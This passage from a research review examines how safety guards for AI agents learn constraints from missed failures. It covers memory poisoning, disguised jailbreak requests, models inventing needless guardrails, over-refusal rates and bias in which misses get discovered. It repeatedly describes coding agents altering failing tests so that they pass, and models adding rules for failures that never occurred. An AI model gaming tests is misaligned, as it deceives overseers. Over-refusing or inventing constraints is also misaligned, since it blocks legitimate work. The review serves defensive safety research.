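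The difference was greater on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that other researchers wrote to look harmful. The original guard refused 57% of them, compared with 34% with Membrane's memory and 94% after retraining without one of the methods. An entry in memory affects only the requests that retrieve it, whereas retraining can make the guard more likely to refuse any request. Peng and colleagues limited this effect in their retrained guard by adjusting its threshold afterwards, which suggests that an operator who retrains a guard should do the same.

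An attacker can also exploit a guard's tendency to become stricter. Choi and colleagues wrote false entries directly into the memory. At the highest dose they tried, entries that presented harmless requests as dangerous raised refusals of harmless requests from 11% to 32%. Entries that presented harmful requests as harmless had almost no effect. Refusals of harmless requests returned to 11% when the program gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight.

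### Where harmless neighbours come from

All these methods are limited by their need for legitimate examples with reliable labels. AgentHarm includes a harmless version of each harmful task, and Liu and colleagues had thousands of labelled harmless episodes. But an operator who has just found the altered test has only one known miss and many unlabelled logs. Those logs contain plenty of legitimate edits to tests, but some edits that look legitimate may be undiscovered misses.

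If a benchmark has no harmless counterparts to its harmful requests, one option is to generate them. Choi and colleagues did this for a chat benchmark, using a language model to write one counterpart for each harmful request. Three of the researchers independently checked 100 of the counterparts. All three judged 97 harmless, and no majority judged any of the other three harmful. All 100 also read like requests that a real user might make.

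In the check, however, the requests averaged only 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how harmful they looked. The model had produced safe requests that were not very close to the dangerous ones, and distant examples do little to show where a limit should be. Even so, the entries written from them helped with harder cases, and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 57% to 34%. On XSTest, another collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals fell from 16% to 9%, and the guard still blocked about 90% of the plainly harmful prompts in that collection. The remaining refusals on OR-Bench-Hard suggest that safe requests closer to the dangerous ones would help. Choi and colleagues also haven't yet shown that a guard can generate harmless counterparts for itself while in use, since they supplied the counterparts in their trials with new attacks.

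An operator can construct a legitimate case very close to the altered test. The operator takes a project in which the function correctly returns 29, changes the assertion to expect 30, and asks an agent to correct the test. The agent should now make exactly the edit that was unsafe before. The operator knows this edit is legitimate because the operator introduced the error and gave permission to fix it. A few more variants, like those that separated the three explanations of the altered test, would show much of the rest of the constraint's proper limit.

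This is much harder when the right verdict depends on the customs of a particular workplace. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a worker may share information with a colleague for routine coordination but may not share a client's insurance details unless the colleague clearly needs them. A language model that invents a similar but harmless case has to guess what counts as a clear need. A wrong guess gives the guard an exception that permits a leak. Someone who knows the workplace has to judge at least the borderline cases.

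The guard's false alarms can show which cases those are. If the guard blocks a legitimate action, that action must resemble something the guard has learned to block, and the resemblance is closer than in most examples a language model would invent. When users override a block, they point the operator to such a case without any extra work. But users also let dangerous actions through, as most of Anthropic's testers did, so the operator needs to check an override before turning it into an exception.

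## What happens when a learned constraint is needless or answers no real failure?

A learned constraint can be too broad even when it comes from a genuine miss, and it can also come from a miss that never happened. This second risk is greatest when a language model reads the episodes and proposes the constraints, because a model told to fix failures may find some where there are none.

*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple board game. Each game had four moves on a four-by-four board. A language model read the records of 12 games and could switch on any of four guards. One repaired malformed moves, another only added notes to the board, a third blocked moves off the board, and the fourth blocked "a special-rule violation". The fourth guard worked only against illegal castling, but the program that generated the games couldn't produce castling moves.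 In the main test, every move was legal and labeled as legal, so the right response was to switch on no guards.

Five models each did the task 12 times in each of two conditions. They never switched on the fourth guard in the 60 runs where no square came up twice within a game, but they switched it on in 15 of the 60 runs where a few of the 12 games happened to include a repeated square. One model explained that a repeated move "violates the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice", a rule that many board games have but this one didn't.

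The models could recognise a genuine violation. When the researchers inserted illegal castling moves, all five models switched on only the fourth guard in every run. They also switched it on in every run when the researchers disguised those moves and removed the word "special" from the guard's description.

One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases behind the 25% average. Two of the five models never made the mistake, and three more that Wang and colleagues tested later made it in 2 of 36 runs. The experiment used only one tiny game, so it shows that models can invent failures but not how often an operator should expect them to.

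The needless guard did no harm in this game because it could block only castling. But the models explained the guard as a ban on repeated squares. If a model had written its own guard to match that explanation, the guard would have blocked legal moves.

### Three conditions that had to coincide

Wang and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time.

| Version of the test | Needless guard switched on |
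|---|---|
| Original, with squares that happened to repeat | 15 of 60 runs |
| Repeated square planted in exactly four games | 13 of 60 |
| Other patterns planted: a shared column, a diagonal or the corner squares | 0 of 180 |
| Added statement that the labels cover every rule of the game | 0 of 60 |
| Instructions that don't assume failures | 0 of 60 |

The pattern had to resemble a rule that the models knew from other games. The models also had to be able to believe that there was an unstated rule, and one added statement removed that possibility. Finally, the instructions had to presuppose failures. The original instructions told the model that it was looking at "failing games" and should remove the failures, while the neutral ones asked which guards the games warranted. With the neutral instructions, GLM-5.1 still noticed the repeated squares but described them as poor strategy. Even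 with a result of 0 in 60, the true rate of the mistake could still be as high as 6%.

An operator could easily create all three conditions by giving a model a week of logs and asking it to find the failures that the guard missed. The logs will contain legitimate edits to tests, which look like tampering. The request also implies that there were failures, but the operator can fix this by asking whether there were any. The possibility of unstated rules is harder to remove, because few operators could truthfully tell the model that their written rules are complete.

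### How needless guards accumulate

A system that keeps improving its guard gives the model many chances to make this mistake. Wang and colleagues simulated such a system by letting the model propose guards in four rounds. The system accepted any proposal that didn't lower its score, the share of games without a failure, and it never removed a guard.

With legal games the score was already perfect, so a needless guard could not change it. The needless guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round, 8 after the second, 10 after the third and 11 after the fourth. The invitation to add guards seems to have been enough to make some models add a needless one, even though the instructions were neutral and each round's prompt displayed the perfect score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had never made the mistake in a single proposal, made it in 5 of its 12 runs here.

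If the chance of adding the guard in any one round is q, the chance that it is present after k rounds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Over the four rounds, q averaged 0.05. At that rate, the chance of the needless guard being present after 20 rounds would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But two of the five models accounted for ten of the 11 cases, and two others for none. If each model kept to its own rate, the guard would be present after 20 rounds in about 93% of runs with each of the first two models and in none with the other two. The average over all five would be about 44%. An operator normally uses one model, so which model it is matters more than the average.

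A stricter system that accepts only improvements would reject the needless guard if it were proposed alone. But when the games included real failures, the needless guard was accepted in 2 of 60 runs because the model had proposed it together with two useful ones, and the three guards together raised the number of games without a failure from 8 to all 12.

### Crediting a guard only for a confirmed failure

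As a remedy, Wang and colleagues judged each guard separately. For every guard it proposed, the model had to name a game with a failure that the guard would stop, and a program checked the claim. Over four rounds, the system accepted both useful guards in all 60 runs and the needless guard in none.

The check has to establish that the failure happened and that this guard would stop it. In one run, GLM-5.1 cited a game with a repeated square, which was not a failure. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited a malformed move, which was a real failure, but the special-rule guard wouldn't have stopped it. The program rejected both claims. LiSA's evidence gate is weaker in this respect because it counts reports without testing whether the new policy would have prevented the mistakes in them.

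In the game, a program could decide with certainty whether a move broke a rule, but for the altered test, a person would first have to confirm that the guard missed a real failure. The operator could then replay the edit with the new constraint active to see whether the guard blocks it. These two steps would exclude constraints with no real failure behind them, but they wouldn't show that the diagnosis was right or that the constraint was narrow enough.

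### When a correct rule costs more than it saves

Even a correct rule that answers a real failure can be needless. Researchers met this problem in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planner that used explanation-based learning to find rules about which steps to try and which to avoid. The rules were supposed to save time, but the planner had to test whether each one applied before it could benefit from it. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, therefore required a rule's total benefits to exceed the total cost of these tests. The difficulty became known as the utility problem. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, give Minton's measure as

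utility = (application frequency × average savings) − match cost

Suppose a rule applies in 1 of every 100 decisions and saves 200 milliseconds when it does, but testing whether it applies takes 5 milliseconds on every decision. Its utility is 0.01 × 200 − 5 = −3 milliseconds per decision, so the planner is faster without it.

PRODIGY estimated these quantities as it worked and discarded any rule that took more time to test than it saved. *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book on the system, reports that it typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules it solved problems two to three times as fast in three test domains, close to the result with handwritten rules. Removing the rules that slowed it down was critical to this result, as was rewriting rules so that they were quicker to test. However, when several rules contributed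 to a saving, the estimates could attribute part of it to an ineffective rule and so undervalue a useful one.

Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other, rather than from successes. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* attributes this to PRODIGY's dependence on explanations that aren't recursive. An explanation of how to reach the bottom block of a tower is recursive, because it has to explain how to remove the block above, then the one above that, and so on. A rule learned from a tower of three blocks may then fit only towers of three. Zito-Wolf notes that explanations of success, unlike explanations of failure, tend to be recursive.

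Each constraint that a guard checks also adds computing time or lengthens the instructions that a model has to read. The constraint may sometimes block legitimate work, too.

### Deleting cases without losing competence

Deleting a rule was safe in PRODIGY because the planner could still solve problems without it, only more slowly. Smyth and Keane pointed out that many case-based systems have no such fallback. If such a system deletes the only case that can solve a certain type of problem, it can no longer solve that type.

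They tested this with a program that estimated house values. It started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems. It then learned new cases as it worked, but could store no more than 75, so once it was full it had to delete a case before storing another.

| How the program chose which case to delete | Test problems it could still solve at the end |
|---|---|
| At random | 86% |
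| Lowest utility | 80% |
| Smyth and Keane's method | 100% |

Deleting by utility did worse than deleting at random, presumably because a case that solves an unusual problem rarely has a chance to save time. Smyth and Keane's method instead ranks cases by whether other stored cases could replace them. A case is pivotal if no other case can solve the problem it came from, and auxiliary if another case can solve every problem it can and more. The method deletes auxiliary cases first, then members of groups that can all solve the same problems, and pivotal cases last. It uses utility only to choose between cases in the same category.

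Suppose a guard has stored 30 cases of agents changing assertions and one of an agent disabling a test in the build settings. Under Smyth and Keane's method, the operator should delete some of the 30 first, because they overlap and no other case can replace the build settings case. Ranking the cases by frequency would instead make the build settings case look the least useful.

The same method would also protect a mistaken case. A report of a failure that never happened may resemble nothing else in the library, which makes it look pivotal. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* found that Smyth and Keane's algorithm is sensitive to noisy cases. Operators should therefore confirm isolated cases before protecting them.

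The method also assumes that the stored cases are a fair sample of future problems. Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, warn that a small library may perform poorly when some problems are much more common than others, even if it preserves competence.

### How EVOLVE audits its tools

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a guard that writes small programs to detect dangers. When a language model determines that an episode calls for such a tool, it writes one, and EVOLVE searches its library for a similar tool to merge it with. A separate step audits the result for logic errors and ten types of security flaw. The model repairs tools that fail the audit, and EVOLVE discards any that still fail after three rounds.

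The audit proved necessary. One tool for protecting genetic data could itself have written sensitive information to a log file. Four security researchers who hadn't worked on EVOLVE found flaws in 86 of the 360 tools they inspected from before the audit (24%), and in 26 of another 360 from after the repairs (7%).

But the audit checks only whether a tool works properly and is secure, not whether it is needed, so a well-written tool against an imaginary danger would pass. EVOLVE does use a model to judge whether each episode calls for a tool, but the model relies on its own analysis of the risk, without confirmation that the guard missed anything. After the audit, EVOLVE's update rule only adds tools to the library. In one experiment the library grew from 21 tools to 84, although merging limited the growth.

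Yang and colleagues removed two parts of the system, one at a time. F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.64 when they replaced the open-ended risk analysis with fixed categories, but only to 0.89 when they stopped merging new tools with old ones. Merging may still help keep the library manageable.

They also froze the finished library and tested a model with and without it on 252 episodes. Accuracy was 78% with the tools and 63% without them. Almost all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that the model flagged 91 of the 97 safe episodes without the tools and 53 with them, and it caught nearly all the unsafe episodes either way. But the tools came from an experiment on the same episodes, and using them took about three times as many calls to the language model. So the comparison doesn't show how much the library would help with new episodes, or how many of its tools are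 needed.

### How SafeCoEvo revises its lessons

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2026) presents a guard that learns at two speeds. After each episode, a language model reads the record and reliable feedback on the outcome, and may revise the instructions, lessons and procedures that the agent receives. Less often, the system retrains the model that judges whether actions are safe. The training rewards correct verdicts and penalises misses more than false alarms.

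SafeCoEvo's revision rules discourage needless additions. The reviewing model should first consider making no change, and should narrow or merge existing procedures before adding one. A new procedure needs evidence from at least three episodes with the same kind of failure, though a short lesson can come from a single episode. Each proposal must cite evidence and list legitimate tasks that the change might disrupt. The model may also undo an earlier change. However, the automatic check before a change takes effect covers only the change's format and does not replay any episodes. The rules also don't call for retiring unused lessons.

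Cheng and colleagues let the system learn from a sequence of 1,024 episodes, then froze it and tested it on 300 others. Of these, 100 tested ordinary safety and 200 involved attacks. The table shows the share of episodes with an unsafe outcome and, in brackets, the share that the agent completed both safely and successfully.

| Version | Ordinary safety | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 17% (67%) | 20% (2%) |
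| Revised instructions and lessons | 23% (59%) | 0% (86.5%) |
| Also retrained on the first 512 episodes | 23% (59%) | 0% (88%) |
| Also retrained on all 1,024 episodes | 17% (65%) | 0% (85%) |

Learning helped a great deal against attacks, which made up about 60% of the training episodes. On ordinary safety, no version that learned did better than the one that hadn't. With 100 episodes, the rise from 17% to 23% could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. An operator who looked only at the combined results would see unsafe outcomes fall from 19% to about 8% and might conclude that all the lessons were worth keeping. Testing each lesson, or at least each group of lessons, on the type of episode it is meant for would better show which ones to keep.

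### Why an idle constraint may still be needed

Neither EVOLVE nor SafeCoEvo has a rule for retiring constraints that never seem to do anything. Such a rule would be hard to write, because a constraint against a rare disaster also seems to do nothing most of the time.

Suppose a constraint prevents an agent from deleting a company's main database. Without it, the agent would delete the database once in 10,000 episodes, at a cost of $100,000, while checking the constraint costs one cent per episode. By Minton's formula, the constraint is worth $10 − $0.01 = $9.99 per episode. But there is a 90% chance that the danger won't arise in the first 1,000 episodes. An operator who then used the observed frequency of zero would calculate a utility of minus one cent per episode and remove the constraint.

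Those 1,000 quiet episodes are weak evidence about whether the constraint is needed. If the operator initially thought the danger was equally likely to be imaginary or to occur at this rate, the quiet period should lower the probability that it is real only from 50% to 47.5%. For rare and severe harms, the guard's record is too short, so the operator has to estimate the frequency and the loss from other knowledge.

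A constraint can also look unused because it works. If the agent reads the constraint in its instructions and obeys it, the guard has no forbidden action to block or record.

Letting a language model decide doesn't solve the problem. In a different simulated task, Wang and colleagues gave models a record of how much each guard had contributed. When the record was accurate, the models removed the needless guards 94% of the time and kept the useful ones. When they falsely recorded a useful guard's contribution as zero, the models removed it 96% of the time. A record that counts only blocked actions would also show zero for the database constraint, so a model might well delete it.

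People can misjudge which guards are needless too. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues initially found that models added defences in 59 of 60 runs where there seemed to be no attacks to defend against. But some of the supposedly harmless texts turned out to contain real attacks, so the defences were justified. After the researchers corrected this and another flaw, the models added defences in 12 of 60 runs with security-related words and 9 of 60 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

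An operator has a stronger reason than idleness to delete a constraint if nobody can confirm the failure it came from and no other knowledge supports it. The same is true if the danger has gone, for instance because the agent no longer has access to the database, or if the constraint duplicates another one. To test for duplication, the operator can switch the constraint off in a sandbox and replay the seed case with several variants. If the guard still blocks them all, the constraint is probably redundant. If the agent simply doesn't attempt the unsafe action, as in several of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, the result is weaker evidence of redundancy.

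When none of these reasons applies but the constraint is burdensome, the operator can reduce the burden instead of deleting the constraint. A quick filter could send only commands that might affect the database to the slower check. If the harm would be minor and reversible, the guard could also allow the actions it would have blocked and log them for the operator to review before deciding whether to keep the constraint.

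## Which misses come to light, and how does that bias what is learned?

An operator can learn only from the misses that someone finds, and some kinds are much easier to find than others. If the guard lets an agent delete a customer's files, the customer will probably complain. If it lets an agent alter a failing test so that it passes, nobody has a reason to look. A guard that learns from its recorded misses will therefore learn a lot about deleted files and little about altered tests, even if the two failures are equally common.

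### How Sangfor finds its guard's misses

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a guard that checks conversations with language models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), the system that has updated this guard since April 2026. SESG deals with new ways of disguising a harmful request and with categories of harm that the guard never learned to recognise.

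Sangfor's security team collects new disguises for harmful requests from client reports, recent research papers, security forums and its own red-team exercises, in which staff attack the guard to find its weaknesses. New categories of harm are harder to spot because the requests look ordinary. The team learns of them mainly from clients. A bank, for example, might report that the guard lets through requests for help with gambling.

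SESG also searches the traffic for categories that no client has reported. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the average distance to the ten most similar conversations in the guard's training data. If that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training conversations, SESG keeps the conversation as unusual. It groups the unusual conversations by similarity and sends each group to the security team once the group reaches 30 conversations. The team decides whether the group represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

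The team takes about two hours to confirm a threat and prepare the evidence, and SESG does most of the remaining work. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category such as gambling, the harmless examples are on the same topic, so the guard has to learn the difference between advice on how to bet and advice against betting. SESG checks the examples and retrains the guard. It deploys the new version if F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when the team did it by hand.

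SESG trains on examples that are difficult for the current guard and on a sample of those it already handles well. When the researchers left out this sample for the gambling threat, the new guard caught 90% of harmful requests and blocked 9% of harmless ones. With the sample, it caught 99% and blocked 1.5%. Even after someone has discovered a threat, training a guard only on the examples that are difficult for it can bias what it learns about that threat.

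Between April and June 2026, 15 threats required an update, and SESG dealt with 14 of them. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and the security team took over. The researchers report detailed results for six of the threats. The table gives the guard's F1 on each one in the original version, the last version before the guard trained on that threat, and the first version after.

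| Threat, in order of training | Original guard | Just before training on it | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about which country owns a territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Requests disguised as role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
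| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

For the last five threats, training on the earlier ones raised F1 by 3 to 11 points, and training on the threat itself then raised it by another 11 to 74. Most of the protection therefore came only after someone had discovered the threat. An operator can't count on constraints learned from known failures to give much protection against kinds of failure that haven't been discovered.

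Sangfor has an interest in these results. Two of the researchers work for the company and a third was an intern there. They chose the six threats and built the test sets mostly from Sangfor's own traffic. The guard also did well on published versions of the three disguises, so those gains aren't limited to Sangfor's data, but the three new categories of harm had no public test. The success rate of 14 out of 15 covers only threats that somebody had found, so it doesn't show how many others got past the guard during the same months.

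### A detector that never fired

In *AdaptiveGuard*, misses come to light only through the detector that triggers updates. The detector flags inputs that are unusually far from both the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the guard's training data. The guard learns nothing from any other input, even if it misclassified that input.

This works well for attacks that look strange. The researchers disguised 1,050 harmful requests in ten ways, including simple codes and translation into Zulu, and the detector flagged about 95% of them. They then tested how quickly the guard could learn to block each type. It usually reached its best result within two updates. However, they ran this test on 992 requests that the detector had already caught, so it measures how well the guard learns from attacks that it discovers. The test left out the requests that the detector missed, from which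 the guard would have learned nothing in live use.

Sangfor's researchers tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. The detector never flagged the misinformation about territorial claims, on which AdaptiveGuard scored only 18.8, or the physical-harm misinformation, on which it scored 70.1. Both scores are close to what Sangfor's own guard scored before training on those threats. The detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the training examples for the other four threats. The researchers gave AdaptiveGuard all of those examples anyway, and it scored between 86 and 94. With only the flagged examples, it would have had much less to learn from.

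Sangfor had a reason to want its own system to do best. The score of 18.8 also partly reflects a difference in rules, because Sangfor's categories follow the content requirements of the jurisdiction where it operates. A guard built elsewhere may have no rule about who owns a territory. But AdaptiveGuard's failure to improve follows directly from its design.

SESG's search is broader, since it looks for unusual meaning instead of unusual form. But if a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, collecting 30 examples takes about three million conversations, even if SESG recognises every example as unusual and puts them all in the same group. A failure that resembles the training data won't reach the group at all. A similar search through the logs of coding agents would probably miss the altered test, because coding agents routinely edit test files. Client reports might not help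 either, unless someone connects the customer's short bill with the edit.

### Recorded and actual misses

A small model shows how uneven discovery distorts an operator's view. Suppose misses of kind k occur mₖ times a month, and the discovery probability for that kind is dₖ. On average, the operator's record will contain

mₖ × dₖ

misses of that kind each month. The operator sees only this product, so a rare failure that everyone notices can look the same as a common failure that hardly anyone does.

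Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files 100 times a month and alters tests 100 times a month, and the guard allows all of it. People discover 50% of the deletions and 2% of the altered tests. The operator then adds a constraint that prevents 90% of the deletions.

| | Deleted files | Altered tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual misses before the fix | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded misses before the fix | 50 | 2 | 52 |
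| Actual misses after the fix | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Recorded misses after the fix | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Recorded misses fall by 87%, but actual misses fall by 45%. Altered tests now make up 91% of actual misses but 29% of recorded ones, so the operator may still think deletions are the main problem.

The operator's choice of what to fix is biased in the same way. A constraint that prevented 90% of the altered tests would stop as many misses as the one against deletions, but it would remove fewer than two recorded cases a month, compared with 45 for the deletion constraint. An operator who ranks proposed constraints by how many recorded misses they would have stopped will start with the failures that are easiest to see.

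A change in how often misses are discovered can also look like a change in safety. If the operator makes it easier to report altered tests and the discovery probability doubles to 4%, the record after the fix will show nine misses a month instead of seven, even though the guard is as good as before. If users instead get tired of filing reports, the guard will seem to improve.

Requiring several confirmed cases before the guard learns makes the bias worse, because it delays learning most for the failures that people seldom discover. If 100 tests are altered each month and each has a 2% chance of being discovered, there is a 13% chance that a month passes without a recorded case. The chance of at least three cases in a month, the number SafeCoEvo requires before it adds a procedure, is 32%. The chance of at least five, which LiSA's gate requires when there are no contradictions, is 5%. Before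 the fix, the deletions would pass all of these thresholds almost every month. To guard against both false reports and hidden failures, an operator could require fewer cases but confirm each one more carefully.

### Giving rare discoveries more weight

An operator who knows the discovery probabilities can correct the record by counting each recorded miss of kind k as 1/dₖ misses. A recorded deletion counts as 1/0.5 = 2 and a recorded altered test as 1/0.02 = 50, so the record before the fix gives 50 × 2 = 100 deletions and 2 × 50 = 100 altered tests, which are the true numbers. The operator can use the same weights in training, so that one recorded altered test influences the guard as much as 25 recorded deletions.

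The correction is right on average but can be far out in any particular month. If each miss has the same independent chance of discovery, the standard error of the estimate, which is its typical distance from the truth, is

√(mₖ(1 − dₖ)/dₖ)

The standard deviation of the estimate is √(100 × 0.5/0.5) = 10 for the deletions and √(100 × 0.98/0.02) = 70 for the altered tests, where the estimate averages 100. In 13% of months nobody records an altered test, so the estimate is zero. In 14% of months people record four or more, so the estimate is at least 200.

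Combining 24 months of records would reduce the standard error to about 14% of the total. But by then the agent and the guard will have changed several times, and the operator will have gone two years without a reliable figure.

Large weights also magnify mistakes in the record. If a user wrongly reports a legitimate correction as an altered test, and nobody catches the mistake, that one report counts as 50 misses. A single misunderstanding could then make a guard trained with these weights much too strict about edits to tests.

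Medical researchers have studied the same problem, which they call verification bias, since at least 1983, when Begg and Greenes published a method for correcting it. To measure how good a screening test is, researchers need to know which patients have the disease. But the definitive check may be a biopsy, and doctors mostly order biopsies for patients who screened positive, so the test's misses stay hidden.

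*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients scanned for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so each of the five missed cancers represents ten, while each of the 50 detected cancers represents 1⅓. After this correction, the scan detects an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. A guard with the same figures would have an estimated miss rate of 43%, compared with 9% before correction.

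The corrected figure depends heavily on a few patients. Cronin and Vickers changed only the number of cancers among the 40 biopsies after a normal scan.

| Missed cancers found | Corrected share of cancers that the scan detects |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

If nobody finds a missed cancer, the method's estimate of missed cancers is zero. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected detection rate of 100% for this reason. Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

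Even a large study can give imprecise estimates if only a small fraction of its patients have the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening programme with 5,000 patients, about 10% of whom had the check. They measured accuracy as the chance that the test gives a higher result to a patient with the disease than to one without it. The true value was 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. Over five repetitions, the corrected estimates fell between 0.55 and 0.85. They calculated that the study was no more precise than one in which 100 patients all had the check. An operator with millions of logged episodes but only a few confirmed misses has a similar problem.

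Researchers often don't realise that their results have this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that the researchers hadn't recognised. A review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54%.

### Where the discovery probabilities come from

The weights are only as accurate as the discovery probabilities used to calculate them. If people discover 1% of altered tests, two recorded cases imply 200 misses, but if they discover 4%, the same two cases imply 50. In the medical example, the researchers know how many patients had a biopsy. An operator usually doesn't know how many changes people checked, because nobody records when a colleague glanced at a change and saw nothing wrong.

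The same quantity appears in machine learning methods that learn from a few confirmed positive examples and many unlabelled ones. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* calls it the propensity score and defines it as the probability that a true positive gets a label, given its features. For instance, whether a sick person sees a doctor may depend on how severe the symptoms are and whether the person can afford the visit. Someone who studied only clinic patients would therefore get a misleading idea of who has the disease.

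Estimating a discovery probability requires a separate way to find the failures. For the report *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services first identified cases in which hospital care harmed patients, then asked the hospitals whether their own reporting and surveillance systems contained those cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 cases were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the answer was unclear for another 16%. The discovery probability was therefore between 35% and 51%.

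In 46% of the missing cases, hospital staff hadn't considered the event to be harm, and in 18%, recording that type of event wasn't standard practice. Someone may have seen each of these events, but it still went unrecorded. An altered test could easily go unrecorded in the same way, because a reviewer who sees that an agent "updated the expected value" may consider it routine maintenance. Discovery, like explanation, depends on the reviewers' domain theory, and a gap in that theory can keep the cases that would reveal it out of the record.

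However, an overall figure like the hospitals' 35% to 51% isn't enough for weighting. The operator needs a separate probability of discovery for each kind of miss, including kinds with few or no confirmed cases. Every probability must be greater than zero, because weighting recorded cases can't estimate a kind of failure that nobody ever discovers. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says this requirement is rarely reasonable when people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. If experts always make the same decision about a certain type of case, the data will never contain the outcome of the alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains exact estimates only by assuming that every type of case has a real chance of being observed, and that this chance depends only on recorded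 information. Without those assumptions, it can at best narrow the answer to a range.

### When a blocked action has no outcome

Somebody might notice the result of an action that the guard allows, but when the guard blocks an action, nobody can see whether it would have done any harm. This second bias hides false alarms in the same way as the first hides misses.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied this situation in courts, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail until the trial. People find out whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases that defendant. A researcher who wants to know whether a computer program would make better decisions therefore has outcomes only for released defendants, who are not a random sample of all defendants. Judges may also have based their choices on things missing from the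 data, such as how a defendant behaved in the courtroom. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to the data coming from the decision process that people are trying to improve.

As a result, a guard's over-broad constraint can look accurate. Suppose a new constraint blocks 100 actions, 80 of which were legitimate. If people complain about 5% of those 80, the operator receives four complaints. An operator who assumes that the other 96 blocks were correct will conclude that the constraint is right 96% of the time, when it is right 20% of the time.

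Whether anyone complains about a false alarm depends on who was waiting for the blocked action. A programmer who asked for a test to be corrected will notice if the test stays the same. But an agent that is told why it was blocked, as in Anthropic's design, may find another way to finish the job. The programmer then gets a slower or clumsier result and may never learn that the guard interfered. Complaints therefore include the false alarms that stop a task completely but leave out many that only make it worse.

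Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around the problem by using differences in how strict judges are. Their method starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The program picks the riskiest of them for detention until the share of defendants still released matches a stricter judge's. The researchers can then compare how many of the defendants released by the program and by the stricter judge failed to appear. This works if the judges deal with similar defendants. An operator could similarly compare a strict version of a guard with a lenient one, using only the actions that the lenient version allowed. But this method can't reveal false alarms among the actions that both versions block.

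Learning theory has a simpler version of the problem. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) analyses a learner that finds out whether its decision was right only when it accepts something. The name comes from sorting apples when the only way to tell whether one is rotten is to taste it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, whose users notice spam in their inbox but seldom check the spam folder for real messages.

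Raman and colleagues compare two cases that show how much it matters which decisions get feedback. A learner is offered apples from an unlimited number of varieties and finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. If exactly one variety is rotten, a learner that tastes everything makes one mistake and then knows which variety to avoid. If exactly one variety is good, a learner that discards everything never finds out which one it is. To find it, the learner has to taste apples that are probably rotten, and even the best method makes a number of mistakes that grows roughly with the square root of the number of apples. The two cases would be equally easy if the learner found out the truth about every apple.

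When a guard that starts out permissive allows a dangerous action, someone may notice the damage, and the operator can then add a constraint. An over-broad constraint is less likely to be corrected this way, because the guard never allows the legitimate exceptions, so no one sees their results.

Raman and colleagues also give a general bound that Helmbold and colleagues proved. Take a learner that always finds out the right answer and makes at most M₊ mistakes by accepting something bad and M₋ by rejecting something good. It is possible to convert this into a learner that gets feedback only when it accepts, and that makes on average no more than

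M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes in T decisions. With M₊ = M₋ = 10 and 10,000 decisions, the guaranteed maximum rises from 20 mistakes to about 642. The real number may be much lower, but the formula shows where the extra mistakes come from. M₊ enters the bound unchanged, while M₋, the number of good things that the learner rejects, is what makes the bound grow with T.

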